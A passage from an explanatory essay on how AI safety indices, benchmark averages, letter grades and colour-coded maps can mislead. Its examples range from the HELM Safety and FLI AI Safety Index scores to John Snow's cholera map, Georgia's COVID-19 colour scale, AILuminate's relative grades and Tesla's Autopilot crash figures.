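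Earlier results also suggest a technical fault. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed BBQ scores of at least 0.93 for six models, including 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would be strange if Google's next models had lost the ability completely. This evidence doesn't prove that the run failed, but it is a good reason to treat the zero as a missing score.

Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also far below what guessing would achieve, but it is included in Mistral's mean. If the cause is the same, this score should also be left out. Mistral's mean would then be about 0.81, level with GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of well behind them. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.63 and 0.49, also far below their predecessors' scores of 0.94 and 0.97. The fault may have affected several models to different degrees, in which case dropping BBQ for every model is the safest choice.

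### Other ways to fill a gap

A builder who leaves a missing score out of the average, as in the published mean, is in effect assuming that the model would have matched its own average on the missing test. This favored Gemini, which had no BBQ score, over Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose BBQ scores lowered their averages. That is why Gemini drops from joint fourth to sixth when BBQ is removed for every model.

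Replacing Gemini's missing score with the other models' average, 0.74, gives it a mean of 0.85 and fifth place. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.96 instead gives it a mean of 0.89 and fourth place. There are arguments for both. A more cautious builder can try the worst and best possible scores, 0 and 1, which put Gemini anywhere from seventh to fourth.

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index has a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max has no score on Agent Red Teaming, which tests whether attackers can make a model misbehave when it acts as an agent. Its overall score of 56.3 is the mean of the other five tests and ranks it fifth of the eight models. Most models do badly on the missing test, and the other seven average 71.7. If Qwen matched that average, its overall score would be 58.9 and it would fall to sixth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. The worst possible score on the missing test would put it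 seventh, and the best would put it third.

If the publisher averages only the available results, a developer therefore gains from having no result on a test it knows its model would fail. There is no sign that Alibaba arranged this, but anyone who can block or delay a test has an incentive to do so.

Readers who have the part scores can also recalculate an average and find errors in it. Gemini's AIR-Bench average in the same appendix is 0.77, but its scores on the four parts are 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85. A weighted average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong or comes from a different run.

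### From 37 indicators to a letter grade

HELM Safety is one of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, and combining them takes more judgement. The seven reviewers each grade the domains that match their expertise. The Future of Life Institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

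| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
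| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The domains count equally, although each contains between four and ten indicators. If a reviewer weighs the indicators within each domain equally, an indicator in Existential Safety makes up 1/24 of the overall score, and one in Information Sharing makes up 1/60. Whether a company supports outside safety research would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its models' system prompts. Reviewers may choose other weights without disclosing them, so outsiders can't work out how much each indicator contributed.

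Alibaba's model has the best HELM Safety score, yet the company gets a D- because most of the index concerns how a company behaves rather than how its model answers test prompts. Under equal weights, HELM Safety contributes 1/54 of the overall score, and all four benchmarks together contribute about 7%. The reviewers called Alibaba's results "stronger than expected", but the company has published no safety framework and got an F for Risk Assessment.

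Meta's position is easier to dispute. It ranks fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba both beat it on Current Harms, with C- against D-. Someone who cares mainly about harm that is happening now would put the three in a different order. That domain would have to carry roughly 40% of the weight, instead of about 17%, for Alibaba to draw level with Meta. (The institute publishes domain results only as letters, so this is an estimate.)

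Missing results also make Meta's grade harder to interpret. Muse Spark has no score on any of the four benchmarks, and the institute sets no rule for how reviewers should treat that. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Meta a D+ for Current Harms, when the institute had benchmark results for an older Meta model. The grade has since dropped to D-, which may reflect the missing results. It may also reflect two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, given that reviewers criticised Meta's record on children's safety.

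The top three places are much more secure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better grade than every other company in all six domains, so no choice of domain weights could move another company into the top three. Weighting the domains by their number of indicators leaves the ranking unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are only 0.01 apart, may swap places.

Comparisons between domains are less reliable than comparisons between companies because different reviewers graded different domains. The institute describes Existential Safety as the industry's weakest domain, which may well be right, but the domain would look weaker than it is if the strictest reviewers happened to grade it. Readers can't check this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A strict reviewer who grades all nine companies lowers every company's score in that domain, which hardly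 affects the order of the companies.

A stricter formula, such as ranking companies by their worst domain, would not help much here. Six of the nine companies have an F in Existential Safety, so they would tie for last, and Meta would rank no higher than Mistral.

### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

xAI had the fourth-highest score in the winter edition, 1.17, and the seventh-highest in the summer, 0.65. Ranks exaggerate movement in that part of the table. In the winter, according to the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, the five companies from fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of one another. Still, a loss of 0.52 is large by any measure.

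The summer edition was also the first since the survey began for which xAI did not submit answers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had presented the five companies' responses to the winter survey as a win for transparency. xAI's missing answers may be connected with its fall, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

Part of the connection is direct, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. Under equal weights, even a fall from the highest possible grade to the lowest on that indicator would lower a company's overall score by only 0.07 points. The indirect effect could be larger, because sixteen of the survey's questions concern whistleblowing, as do three of the four Governance indicators. Most of the points xAI lost came from Governance, where its grade fell from D to F, and Information Sharing,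 where it fell from C to D.

But reviewers also criticized xAI for reasons that have little to do with the survey. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that ties dangerous test results to release decisions. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, slightly more than xAI, and Z.ai lost 0.24 despite answering the summer survey. The panel also gained a member between the editions. The published grades don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

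### Two risk indices that can disagree about the trend

Builders of a safety index also have to decide whether to include a model's ability. The Center for AI Safety excludes it as far as possible, to guard against safetywashing.

Concordia AI's Risk Index, unlike the Center's index of the same name, combines how capable a model is in a dangerous field with how well its safeguards work. It rates a model as riskier if the model knows more about attacking computer networks, for example, even if it refuses harmful requests as often as before.

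Suppose one index reports only the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and another multiplies that percentage by the model's capability. The two indexes can rank the same models in opposite orders.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (out of 100) | 50 | 80 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 40% | 30% |
| Safety-only index | 40 | 30 |
| Capability × share fulfilled | 20 | 24 |

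The safety-only index falls by a quarter, while the combined index rises by a fifth. The newer model is 1.6 times as capable as the older one, so it would have to fulfil fewer than 25% of harmful requests for the combined index to fall.

Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, contains a similar case. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about as safe. An index of safeguards alone would have shown little difference between the two groups, but one that includes capability puts the reasoning models at higher risk.

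Concordia AI also reported that its index had reached record highs in all four of its fields within a year, with increases of 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the highest value any model has reached, which can't go down. Each new model is another chance to break the record, so it can rise even if the typical model stays the same. Within some model families, including DeepSeek and Qwen, the index rose early and then fell in three of the four fields. The record is the right figure for someone worried about the most dangerous model available, but it is weak evidence of whether developers are becoming more careless.

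Both approaches are reasonable, but for different purposes. A regulator deciding how much to worry about biological weapons should consider capability, because a weak model without safeguards can't help an attacker much. Someone judging whether a developer has done its job should look at the safeguards. A rise in Concordia AI's index isn't evidence that safeguards are getting worse, and a fall in the Center's index isn't evidence that the danger is shrinking.

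### Tests as voters

Could a better formula remove these disagreements? A theorem from the study of elections suggests that it can't, at least if the formula uses only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in the early 1950s. Applied to benchmarks, each test is a voter that ranks the models, and the index is the result of the election. It seems reasonable to want four things:

- The rule gives a complete, consistent ranking whatever the tests' results are.
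- If every test puts one model above another, so does the index.
- The order of two models in the index depends only on how the tests order those two.
- No single test determines the whole ranking regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four once there are at least three models.

Majority voting among the five HELM Safety tests, where the better of two models is the one that wins on more tests, fails to rank three of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GLM 5.1 by three tests to two, GLM 5.1 beats DeepSeek V4 Pro by three to two, and DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by four to one. Each model therefore loses to one of the others. This is still true when Gemini's doubtful BBQ score is left out.

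Adding up each model's places on the five tests does give a ranking, but it breaks the third condition.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| BBQ | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| XSTest | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Sum of places (lower is better) | 11 | 9 | 10 |

Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro or Z.ai's GLM 5.1 looks safer depends on whether Google's model is in the table. When it is, DeepSeek V4 Pro is ahead, with a sum of 9 to GLM 5.1's 10 (lower is better). Removing Google's model changes the sums to 8 and 7, which puts GLM 5.1 ahead.

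Rankings also discard the size of the gaps between scores. In this example, GLM 5.1's 0.99 to 0.98 win over DeepSeek V4 Pro on AnthropicRedTeam counts as much as its 1.00 to 0.49 win on BBQ, even though the smaller gap may be due to chance.

Averaging the scores themselves avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the size of each difference. Removing a third model doesn't change the mean scores of the other two. But the scores have to be comparable, so that 0.1 on a jailbreak test means as much as 0.1 on a bias test, and nobody has shown that they are. Min–max normalisation puts the tests on the same scale but makes each model's score depend on the other models again, as Mistral's effect on Claude and GPT illustrates.

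In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt examined how serious these problems are in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured diversity by how much the order of the models differs between tests within a benchmark, and stability by how little the overall ranking moves after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding irrelevant models. The more diverse benchmarks were less stable.

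If five tests all rank the models in the same order, any sensible formula will return that order, but four of the tests are unnecessary. If the tests disagree, each adds information, and the ranking depends on how the formula combines them. The item response study of 134 models found that safety tests disagree considerably, so rankings based on broad safety indices are likely to be fragile. A publisher can make its index more stable by adding tests that resemble one another, such as a second and third set of harmful requests, but this would make the index a worse guide to overall safety.

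### The case for a single number

People who publish indices know that a single number loses information, but they argue that anyone making a decision has to compare the options, with or without a written formula. If a firm choosing one of eight models gets only the separate scores, its managers will combine them in their heads, perhaps giving most weight to the test they have heard of. A published formula at least lets others check and dispute the weights.

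The HELM Safety scores support this defence. The eight models form 28 pairs, and in only nine does one model do at least as well as the other on all five tests and better on at least one. To rank the other 19 pairs, someone has to decide how much one kind of failure matters compared with another. Some of these decisions are easy, as when Grok 4.3 beats Mistral Large 3 on four tests and loses the fifth by 0.01. But a publisher who refused to make any of them would leave most pairs unranked.

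The Future of Life Institute also argues that comparable ratings put "reputational pressure" on companies to improve. A grade reaches more people than an appendix, and a company can ignore 37 separate findings more easily than a headline that ranks it last.

The argument that rankings give developers an incentive to improve is strongest where the ranking hardly depends on the formula. Google DeepMind leads Meta under any choice of domain weights, so the ranking can fairly put some pressure on Meta. It would make no sense to shame Z.ai for scoring 0.88 or to praise it for beating Alibaba's 0.87.

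Many decisions also don't require a full ranking. A hospital choosing a chatbot could require a score of at least 0.9 on every HELM Safety test, which only Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max would meet, and then choose among those three on price. Under this rule, a high score on one test can't make up for a score below 0.9 on another. No one has to assign weights to the tests, but someone has to justify the 0.9 threshold.

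An average can hide useful disagreement among results. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) keeps separate labels for whether a model completed a task, followed the policy and refused appropriately, and treats conflicts between the labels as clues to what went wrong. A developer trying to fix GLM 5.1 would learn little from its HELM Safety average of 0.81, but could start by investigating its score of 0.46 on XSTest, which checks for both unnecessary refusals and failures to refuse.

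## How have maps and colour-coded displays misled with correct numbers?

After combining its results, a publisher has to choose how to display them, often as a colour or a grade, like the letter grades in the AI Safety Index. Makers of statistical maps have faced similar choices for two centuries, including which quantity to shade, how to draw the areas and where one shade changes to the next. Each choice can change what readers conclude from the same data.

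### Shading France by schooling and crime

On 30 November 1826, the French engineer and economist Charles Dupin used a map to illustrate a lecture on the education of workers. Hypergeo, a French geography reference site, calls it the first choropleth map, meaning a map that shades each area according to a number. According to Korycka-Skorupa and Pasławski (2017), it shaded 85 departments by the number of inhabitants for every boy at school, so girls' schooling did not affect it. Departments with fewer schoolboys relative to their population got darker shades. Dupin took the result as evidence that northern France was more developed than the south, with the divide running from Saint-Malo to Geneva.

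The way Dupin expressed the ratio also affects the shading. Suppose three departments have 20, 50 and 200 inhabitants per schoolboy. If a mapmaker uses two shades and separates them at the midpoint of the range, 110, the middle department gets the same shade as the best one. The same departments have 50, 20 and 5 schoolboys per 1,000 inhabitants. The midpoint of that range is 27.5, so the middle department gets the same shade as the worst one.

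In 1829, the lawyer André-Michel Guerry and Adriano Balbi put maps of schooling, crimes against persons and crimes against property on one sheet, *Statistique comparée de l'état de l'instruction et du nombre des crimes*. The maps showed more property crime in the better-schooled north of France, although many reformers expected schooling to reduce crime. Guerry's 1833 essay also covered suicide. *A.-M. Guerry's Moral Statistics of France* (Friendly, 2007) describes the essay as perhaps the first comprehensive study to relate such variables. Guerry ranked the departments on each subject and shaded the worse ones darker.

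His crime figures counted people accused in the higher criminal courts, so they left out petty theft, which went to lower courts, and crimes for which nobody stood trial. Two departments with equal amounts of theft could therefore get different shades if one had more active police.

Even perfect counts would not have shown that educated people stole more. Thieves in a rich, well-schooled department may have been mostly illiterate people who found more to steal there. Inferring how individuals behave from the averages of the areas they live in is called the ecological fallacy.

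### Moving the boundaries

In the late summer of 1854, cholera killed more than 500 people around Golden Square in London. The physician John Snow later published a map that marks the deaths house by house, and the marks cluster around a water pump in Broad Street. In *The Lancet*, Brody objects to the popular story that Snow discovered the cause by studying a map. Snow had argued in 1849, in a book without maps, that cholera spread through water. Deaths were already falling when the authorities removed the pump's handle.

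The map is still good evidence, partly because Snow plotted individual deaths. If he had shaded districts instead, the result would have depended on where the boundaries ran. *How to Lie with Maps*, by the geographer Mark Monmonier, groups the same deaths into areas and shows that the cluster at the pump stands out with some boundaries and disappears with others.

Suppose six blocks in a row have 100 residents each and suffer 2, 2, 20, 20, 2 and 2 deaths, with the pump between the third and fourth blocks. If the mapmaker groups the blocks in pairs, the three areas have death rates of 2%, 20% and 2%, and the cluster around the pump is visible. If the mapmaker groups them in threes, the boundary at the pump splits the cluster evenly, so both areas have a rate of 8% and the cluster no longer shows on the map.

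Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem because people draw the boundaries of most areas and can redraw them, as Wong (2004) explains in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning* divides the problem into two effects. Results can change when small areas are merged into larger ones (scale), or when the number of areas stays the same but their boundaries move (zoning).

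Charles Gehlke and Katherine Biehl described the scale effect in 1934. They compared juvenile delinquency with monthly rents using census data from Cleveland, and found a correlation of −0.50 across 252 small tracts. As they merged the tracts into fewer, larger areas, the correlation grew stronger, reaching −0.76 with 25 areas, even though the underlying data were the same.

The correlation grew because neighbouring tracts resemble each other. Merging them averages out local variation but keeps the broad pattern of poor and rich districts. Merging tracts at random would not systematically strengthen a correlation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) name the similarity of neighbouring places as a primary source of the problem.

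Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, who named the problem in 1979, found a correlation of about 0.35 between the Republican share of the vote and the share of older residents across Iowa's 99 counties. By regrouping the counties into a few larger regions, they could get anything from a strongly negative correlation to an almost perfect positive one.

Six places are enough to reproduce this. In this example, towns A to F are equal in size and sit in order around a lake, so each borders two others and F borders A.

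| Town | Adults who cannot read | Thefts per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 5 |
| C | 2% | 9 |
| D | 6% | 1 |
| E | 2% | 9 |
| F | 10% | 5 |

Across the six towns, illiteracy and theft have a weak correlation of −0.27. There are two ways to merge neighbours into three districts.

| Districts | Illiteracy | Thefts per 1,000 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+B, C+D, E+F | 2%, 4%, 6% | 3, 5, 7 | +1 |
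| B+C, D+E, F+A | 2%, 4%, 6% | 7, 5, 3 | −1 |

An official with the first set of districts would conclude that illiteracy goes with crime, and one with the second set would conclude the opposite. A correlation across only three districts swings easily, so a reader could reasonably suspect that I chose extreme numbers. But the Iowa result doesn't seem to depend on one unusual election. In *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, correlations from artificial data laid out on Iowa's pattern of neighbouring counties behaved similarly.

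Computers have made the problem harder to excuse. *Re-engineering 1991 census geography*, which describes methods for designing new census areas, points out that analysts once had little choice of areas and now have plenty. They can use that freedom to find sensible districts or to search for ones that give the result they want. Lee and colleagues still regard the problem as unresolved.

### Eight counties, two maps

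Once the areas are fixed, the mapmaker must choose the class breaks, the values at which one shade changes to the next. Two common methods are equal intervals, which divide the range of values into equal steps, and quantiles, which put the same number of areas in each class. The next table applies both to eight invented counties, with shades from 1 (lightest) to 4 (darkest).

| County | Cases per 1,000 residents | Equal intervals | Quantiles |
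|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| H | 42 | 4 | 4 |

The rates range from 2 to 42, so the equal intervals break at 12, 22 and 32. The equal-interval map shows one dark county in a pale state, which would suit an official who wants to call the outbreak local. The quantile map shows half the state in dark shades. It gives G and H the same shade, although H's rate is three times G's, and gives different shades to D and E, whose rates differ by 1.

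The first map misleads mostly because of one extreme value, H. If the mapmaker excludes H when calculating the intervals, the breaks fall at 5, 8 and 11. A to D are then in the lightest class, E and F are in the next two, and G is with H in the darkest.

Suppose every county's rate doubles. If the mapmaker recalculates the breaks by either method, the new map has the same shading as the old one. If the mapmaker keeps the old quantile breaks (3.5, 5.5 and 11.5), counties A to F get darker, while G and H keep the darkest shade. After a second doubling, seven of the eight counties would be in the darkest class, and the map would no longer distinguish high rates from very high ones.

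In *Lying with Maps*, Ingram reports Monmonier's view that a mapmaker's choices of classes, areas and colours are small lies. Mapmakers can't avoid some of these lies, because a shaded map needs breaks between classes and no set of breaks suits every purpose.

### Georgia's moving colour scale

In July 2020, the health department of the US state of Georgia used an online map to show COVID-19 cases per 100,000 residents in each county. The journalist Walker Bragman reported that the map had barely changed in two weeks, although the seven-day average of new cases had risen by 47%. Three of the state's 159 counties were red on 2 July and three on 17 July. Between those dates, the department had raised the upper limit of the lowest colour band from 620 cases per 100,000 to 949.

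A county could therefore look better on the map while its case rate rose. For example, a county that went from 700 to 910 cases per 100,000 would have dropped into the lowest class.

Henry and Cherokee counties in Georgia stayed in the lowest class in mid-July 2020 because its upper limit had risen from 620 to 949 cases per 100,000 people. *Georgia Situation Report COVID-19* (2020), from the state's emergency management agency (GEMA), lists 1,243 cases in Henry and 1,348 in Cherokee on 1 July. GEMA's *Situation Report #119* (2020) lists 1,976 and 1,927 by 16 July. With populations of about 235,000 and 259,000, Henry went from roughly 530 to 840 cases per 100,000 and Cherokee from 520 to 745.

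Bragman's article is the only source for the limits. It is hostile to the state's governor and presents the changes as an attempt to obscure the crisis. The department did not dispute changing the scale. Its spokesperson, Nancy Nydam, said that the maps were for comparing counties at a given time and that readers should not compare one map with another. Without resets, she said, "the entire map would end up one color". The website had a separate chart for the trend.

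Her explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The counts were cumulative, so on a fixed scale every county would eventually have reached the top class. But people who check a map every few days compare it with what they remember, whatever its makers intend. The limit also fell to 819 on 18 July and rose back to 907 within days, so even a reader who studied the key could not easily follow the trend. Jennifer Nuzzo of Johns Hopkins University told Bragman that the changing classes made it hard to see how much worse things had become.

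On 28 July the Georgia Department of Public Health announced a new rule in *Improvements Coming to COVID-19 Daily Status Report* (2020). It would recalculate the colour scale every four weeks, exclude outliers from the calculation and publish the old maps whenever the scale changed. It also added a map of cases from the previous two weeks, a count that can fall as well as rise. The department's archive page, *County Level COVID-19 Maps*, repeats the rule. Readers could now compare maps within each four-week period, but the colours still changed meaning at every reset.

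### The day the US map changed colour

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed what its map measured rather than the cut-offs between colours. Since September 2020 it had rated the spread of COVID-19 in each county by new cases and the share of tests that were positive. On 25 February 2022 it introduced "community levels", which were based mainly on hospital data. CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) gives the thresholds.

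| New cases per 100,000 in a week | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | 10 to 19.9 admissions or 10% to 14.9% of beds | 20 or more admissions or at least 15% of beds |
| 200 or more | Not possible | Under 10 admissions and under 10% of beds | 10 or more admissions or at least 10% of beds |

"Admissions" means weekly new COVID-19 hospital patients per 100,000 residents, and "beds" means the share of staffed hospital beds that COVID-19 patients occupy. The level depends on the worse of the two figures. The CDC recommended indoor masks for everyone only at the high level.

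About 95% of US counties still had enough transmission that week for CDC to recommend masks under its old system, but fewer than half met the threshold for masks under the new one. Both figures describe the same week, so the difference comes entirely from the change in definition.

Conditions were improving too. CDC (2022) said at its press briefing that more than half of counties, with about 70% of the population, were now at low or medium levels, compared with about a third of counties a week earlier. The comparison is fair because CDC applied the new definition to both weeks. National case numbers also fell, with the CDC average for the week to 23 February 37.7% lower than the week before. By 3 March, CDC put more than 90% of the population at low or medium levels. The old map could show hardly any of this improvement because nearly every county was above the mask threshold.

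CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said the main reason for the change was immunity. So many people had been vaccinated or previously infected that a given number of cases led to less severe disease, and the agency wanted to protect people at high risk and keep hospitals from overflowing. A reporter from San Jose objected that his readers mostly wanted to avoid catching the virus. Under that morning's rules, he said, CDC would have recommended masks in nearly all of California, and under the new map it might tell the same people to take them off. Another reporter asked about people with long COVID who had never been in hospital, and Walensky confirmed that the new measure was based only on current hospital use.

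The old map was better for someone judging their risk of catching the virus at the shops, and the new one was better for someone planning hospital staffing. The CDC kept publishing transmission data but tied its mask advice to the new hospital map.

Some press coverage oversimplified the new rule. Planetizen's *CDC Relaxes Guidance to Allow Most Americans to Ditch Masking* described 200 weekly cases per 100,000 as the new limit for low and medium levels, about four times the old limit. But a county with a rate of 1,000 could be at the medium level if its hospitals had few COVID patients, and one with a rate of 150 could be at the high level if its hospitals were full.

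CDC also had to choose which areas its hospital figures would cover. Many counties have no hospital, so it used health service areas, which are groups of one or more counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. This avoids treating a county as having no patients because it has no hospital, but it can also hide a local outbreak. Suppose three counties of equal population share an area and their residents have admission rates of 30, 4 and 4. The area's rate is 12.7, so if there are few new cases, all three counties are rated medium. Rated separately, one would be high and two would be low.

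### How well did the new colours predict trouble?

CDC tested its county levels against later events, which many publishers of colour-coded displays do not do. Using data from March 2021 to January 2022, it compared pairs of counties at different levels and measured how often the one at the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. Random guessing would score 0.5. For hospital outcomes, the old levels averaged 0.65 to 0.69 and the new ones 0.71 to 0.80.

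That comparison somewhat favours the new measure, which uses hospital figures to predict hospital figures. Deaths are a fairer test because neither measure includes them. On deaths, the old levels scored 0.60 to 0.61 and the new ones 0.63 to 0.65, a real but small improvement.

The tests did little to settle where the thresholds should go. CDC tried six combinations, and their average scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.81. Its document is inconsistent about which one it adopted. According to the text, CDC selected the lower thresholds for hospital beds, under which 10% occupancy counts as high, but the table of adopted levels uses the higher ones, with 15%. Both score 0.81. In a county with 12% of its beds occupied, few new cases and few admissions, CDC would have told people to wear masks under the lower thresholds but not under the higher ones.

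### Grades that depend on other models

MLCommons' AILuminate grades have class breaks too, and they can move. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, set out the rule. The benchmark calculates the percentage of a system's answers that violate its guidelines and divides it by the percentage for a reference system:

relative ratio = system's share of unsafe answers / reference system's share of unsafe answers

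Only the top grade has a fixed limit on unsafe answers, set at 0.1%, or 12 of the 12,000 answers in the official test. The limits for the other grades depend on the reference, and the last two columns show them for two assumed references.

| Grade | Relative ratio | If the reference fails 2% | If the reference fails 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Not used | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | 0.5 or less | Up to 1% | Up to 0.5% |
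| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1% to 3% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Fair | 1.5 to just under 3 | 3% to 6% | 1.5% to 3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 6% or more | 3% or more |

Switching from the first reference to the second would lower a system that gives unsafe answers 2% of the time from Good to Fair, and one at 4% from Fair to Poor, even though neither system had changed.

MLCommons sets the reference at the worse of the scores from the two safest "accessible" systems, which have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone. Georgia's limits rose as the outbreak grew, which kept counties in pale colours. AILuminate's should fall as small open models get safer, which lowers the grades of systems that don't change. A reader who doesn't know that the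 limits move will misjudge the trend in both cases.

The published grades suggest how much the choice of reference matters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates four of its 15 systems from 2024 Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B is the only accessible system rated Very Good. If the reference came from this list, it was the second-safest accessible system, and Gemma gave at most half as many unsafe answers as the reference did. If MLCommons had used the better of the two scores instead of the worse, the reference rate would have been at most half as high. Two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 Mini, would then have fallen from Good to Fair or Poor. Releasing one more small model as safe as Gemma would have had the same effect.

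Relative grades are useful when the test prompts change. If MLCommons replaces its prompts with harder ones, every system will give more unsafe answers, and fixed limits would make the whole field seem less safe. A ratio largely cancels out that change, but it would also cancel out a real deterioration. If every system, including the reference, began to give twice as many unsafe answers, all the grades below Excellent would stay the same.

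A ratio does not cancel out every error, however. Ghosh and colleagues write that their automated judge wrongly flags many safe answers, but that the same bias in the reference system substantially reduces the effect on grades. False alarms still pull the ratios towards 1. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones:

| | True unsafe rate | Measured rate | True ratio and grade | Measured ratio and grade |
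|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 1.89% | 1 | 1 |
| Safer system | 0.4% | 1.36% | 0.4, Very Good | 0.72, Good |
| Less safe system | 3% | 3.67% | 3, Poor | 1.94, Fair |

The safer system loses a grade and the less safe system gains one, so the display makes them look more alike than they are. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

A single grade can also hide differences between systems. A system at 1.4 times the reference rate gives more than twice as many unsafe answers as one at 0.6 times, but both are graded Good. The boundaries between hazard categories also affect the grades, because the benchmark counts each unsafe answer under the category of its prompt. If a prompt about defamation produces an answer that helps someone commit fraud, the answer lowers the defamation grade but does not affect the grade for non-violent crime.

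MLCommons wants the overall grade to help non-specialists answer questions such as whether to buy a system, so the wording of the grades matters. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and the "minimum acceptable" level in another. The formula supports only the first description, because a Good grade means that a system scores close to the best small open models of its time. It doesn't show whether those models are safe enough for a hospital or a school.

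MLCommons requires anyone who advertises a grade to state the benchmark's version and the date they retrieved the result. Buyers need both, because a Very Good grade from 2024 may allow a quite different share of unsafe answers than one from 2026.

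## What changes when a dashboard counts crashes and incidents instead of test scores?

AILuminate's grades come from prompts that testers wrote, so buyers have to guess how the grades relate to harm in actual use. Makers of self-driving cars can count harm directly, because their AI systems cover millions of miles on public roads and crashes usually leave a record. Tesla and Waymo both publish dashboards of crash data. Both companies still have to decide which crashes to count, which miles to divide by and which human drivers to compare the result with.

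### Nine times safer than whom?

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and remains responsible. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, against a US average of one every 702,000, according to Hareyan in *Tesla’s New Safety Report Shows How Many Times Autopilot Is Safer Than Humans*. The claim that Autopilot is nine times safer comes from this comparison. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* also reports one crash every 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without Autopilot. Compared with those cars, Teslas using Autopilot went only 6.4 times as far per crash.

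Electrek (2025) lists other problems with the comparison. Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint. People use Autopilot mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, while the national average covers all roads. Tesla owners also tend to have newer cars and higher incomes than other drivers. Tesla doesn't publish the number of crashes or miles, so outsiders can't redo the calculation.

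Driver takeovers also complicate the count. Tesla includes a crash if Autopilot was on at any time in the last five seconds before impact, so it cannot blame the driver for a last-moment handover. But drivers often switch Autopilot off earlier, to change lanes or leave a motorway, which are riskier moments. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, suggests that drivers may also take over because the road has become difficult, in which case some of the later crashes arguably belong in Autopilot's count. And when a driver grabs the wheel in time, there is no crash to count, so Tesla's figure measures the software and the driver together.

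### Adjusting for the road

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of Autopilot's advantage comes from motorways. It uses 11 of Tesla's quarterly reports, from mid-2018 to early 2021, to compare Autopilot with ordinary driving in Teslas that had safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

He took two missing figures from other research. A study of 28 cars, nearly all Teslas, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of the other miles. A larger study of 3,500 US drivers found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off motorways as on them.

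In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If r is its rate on motorways, then

0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9, so r = 22.32

Drivers in the larger study did 28% of their miles on motorways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be

0.28 × 22.32 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.32 = 38.6

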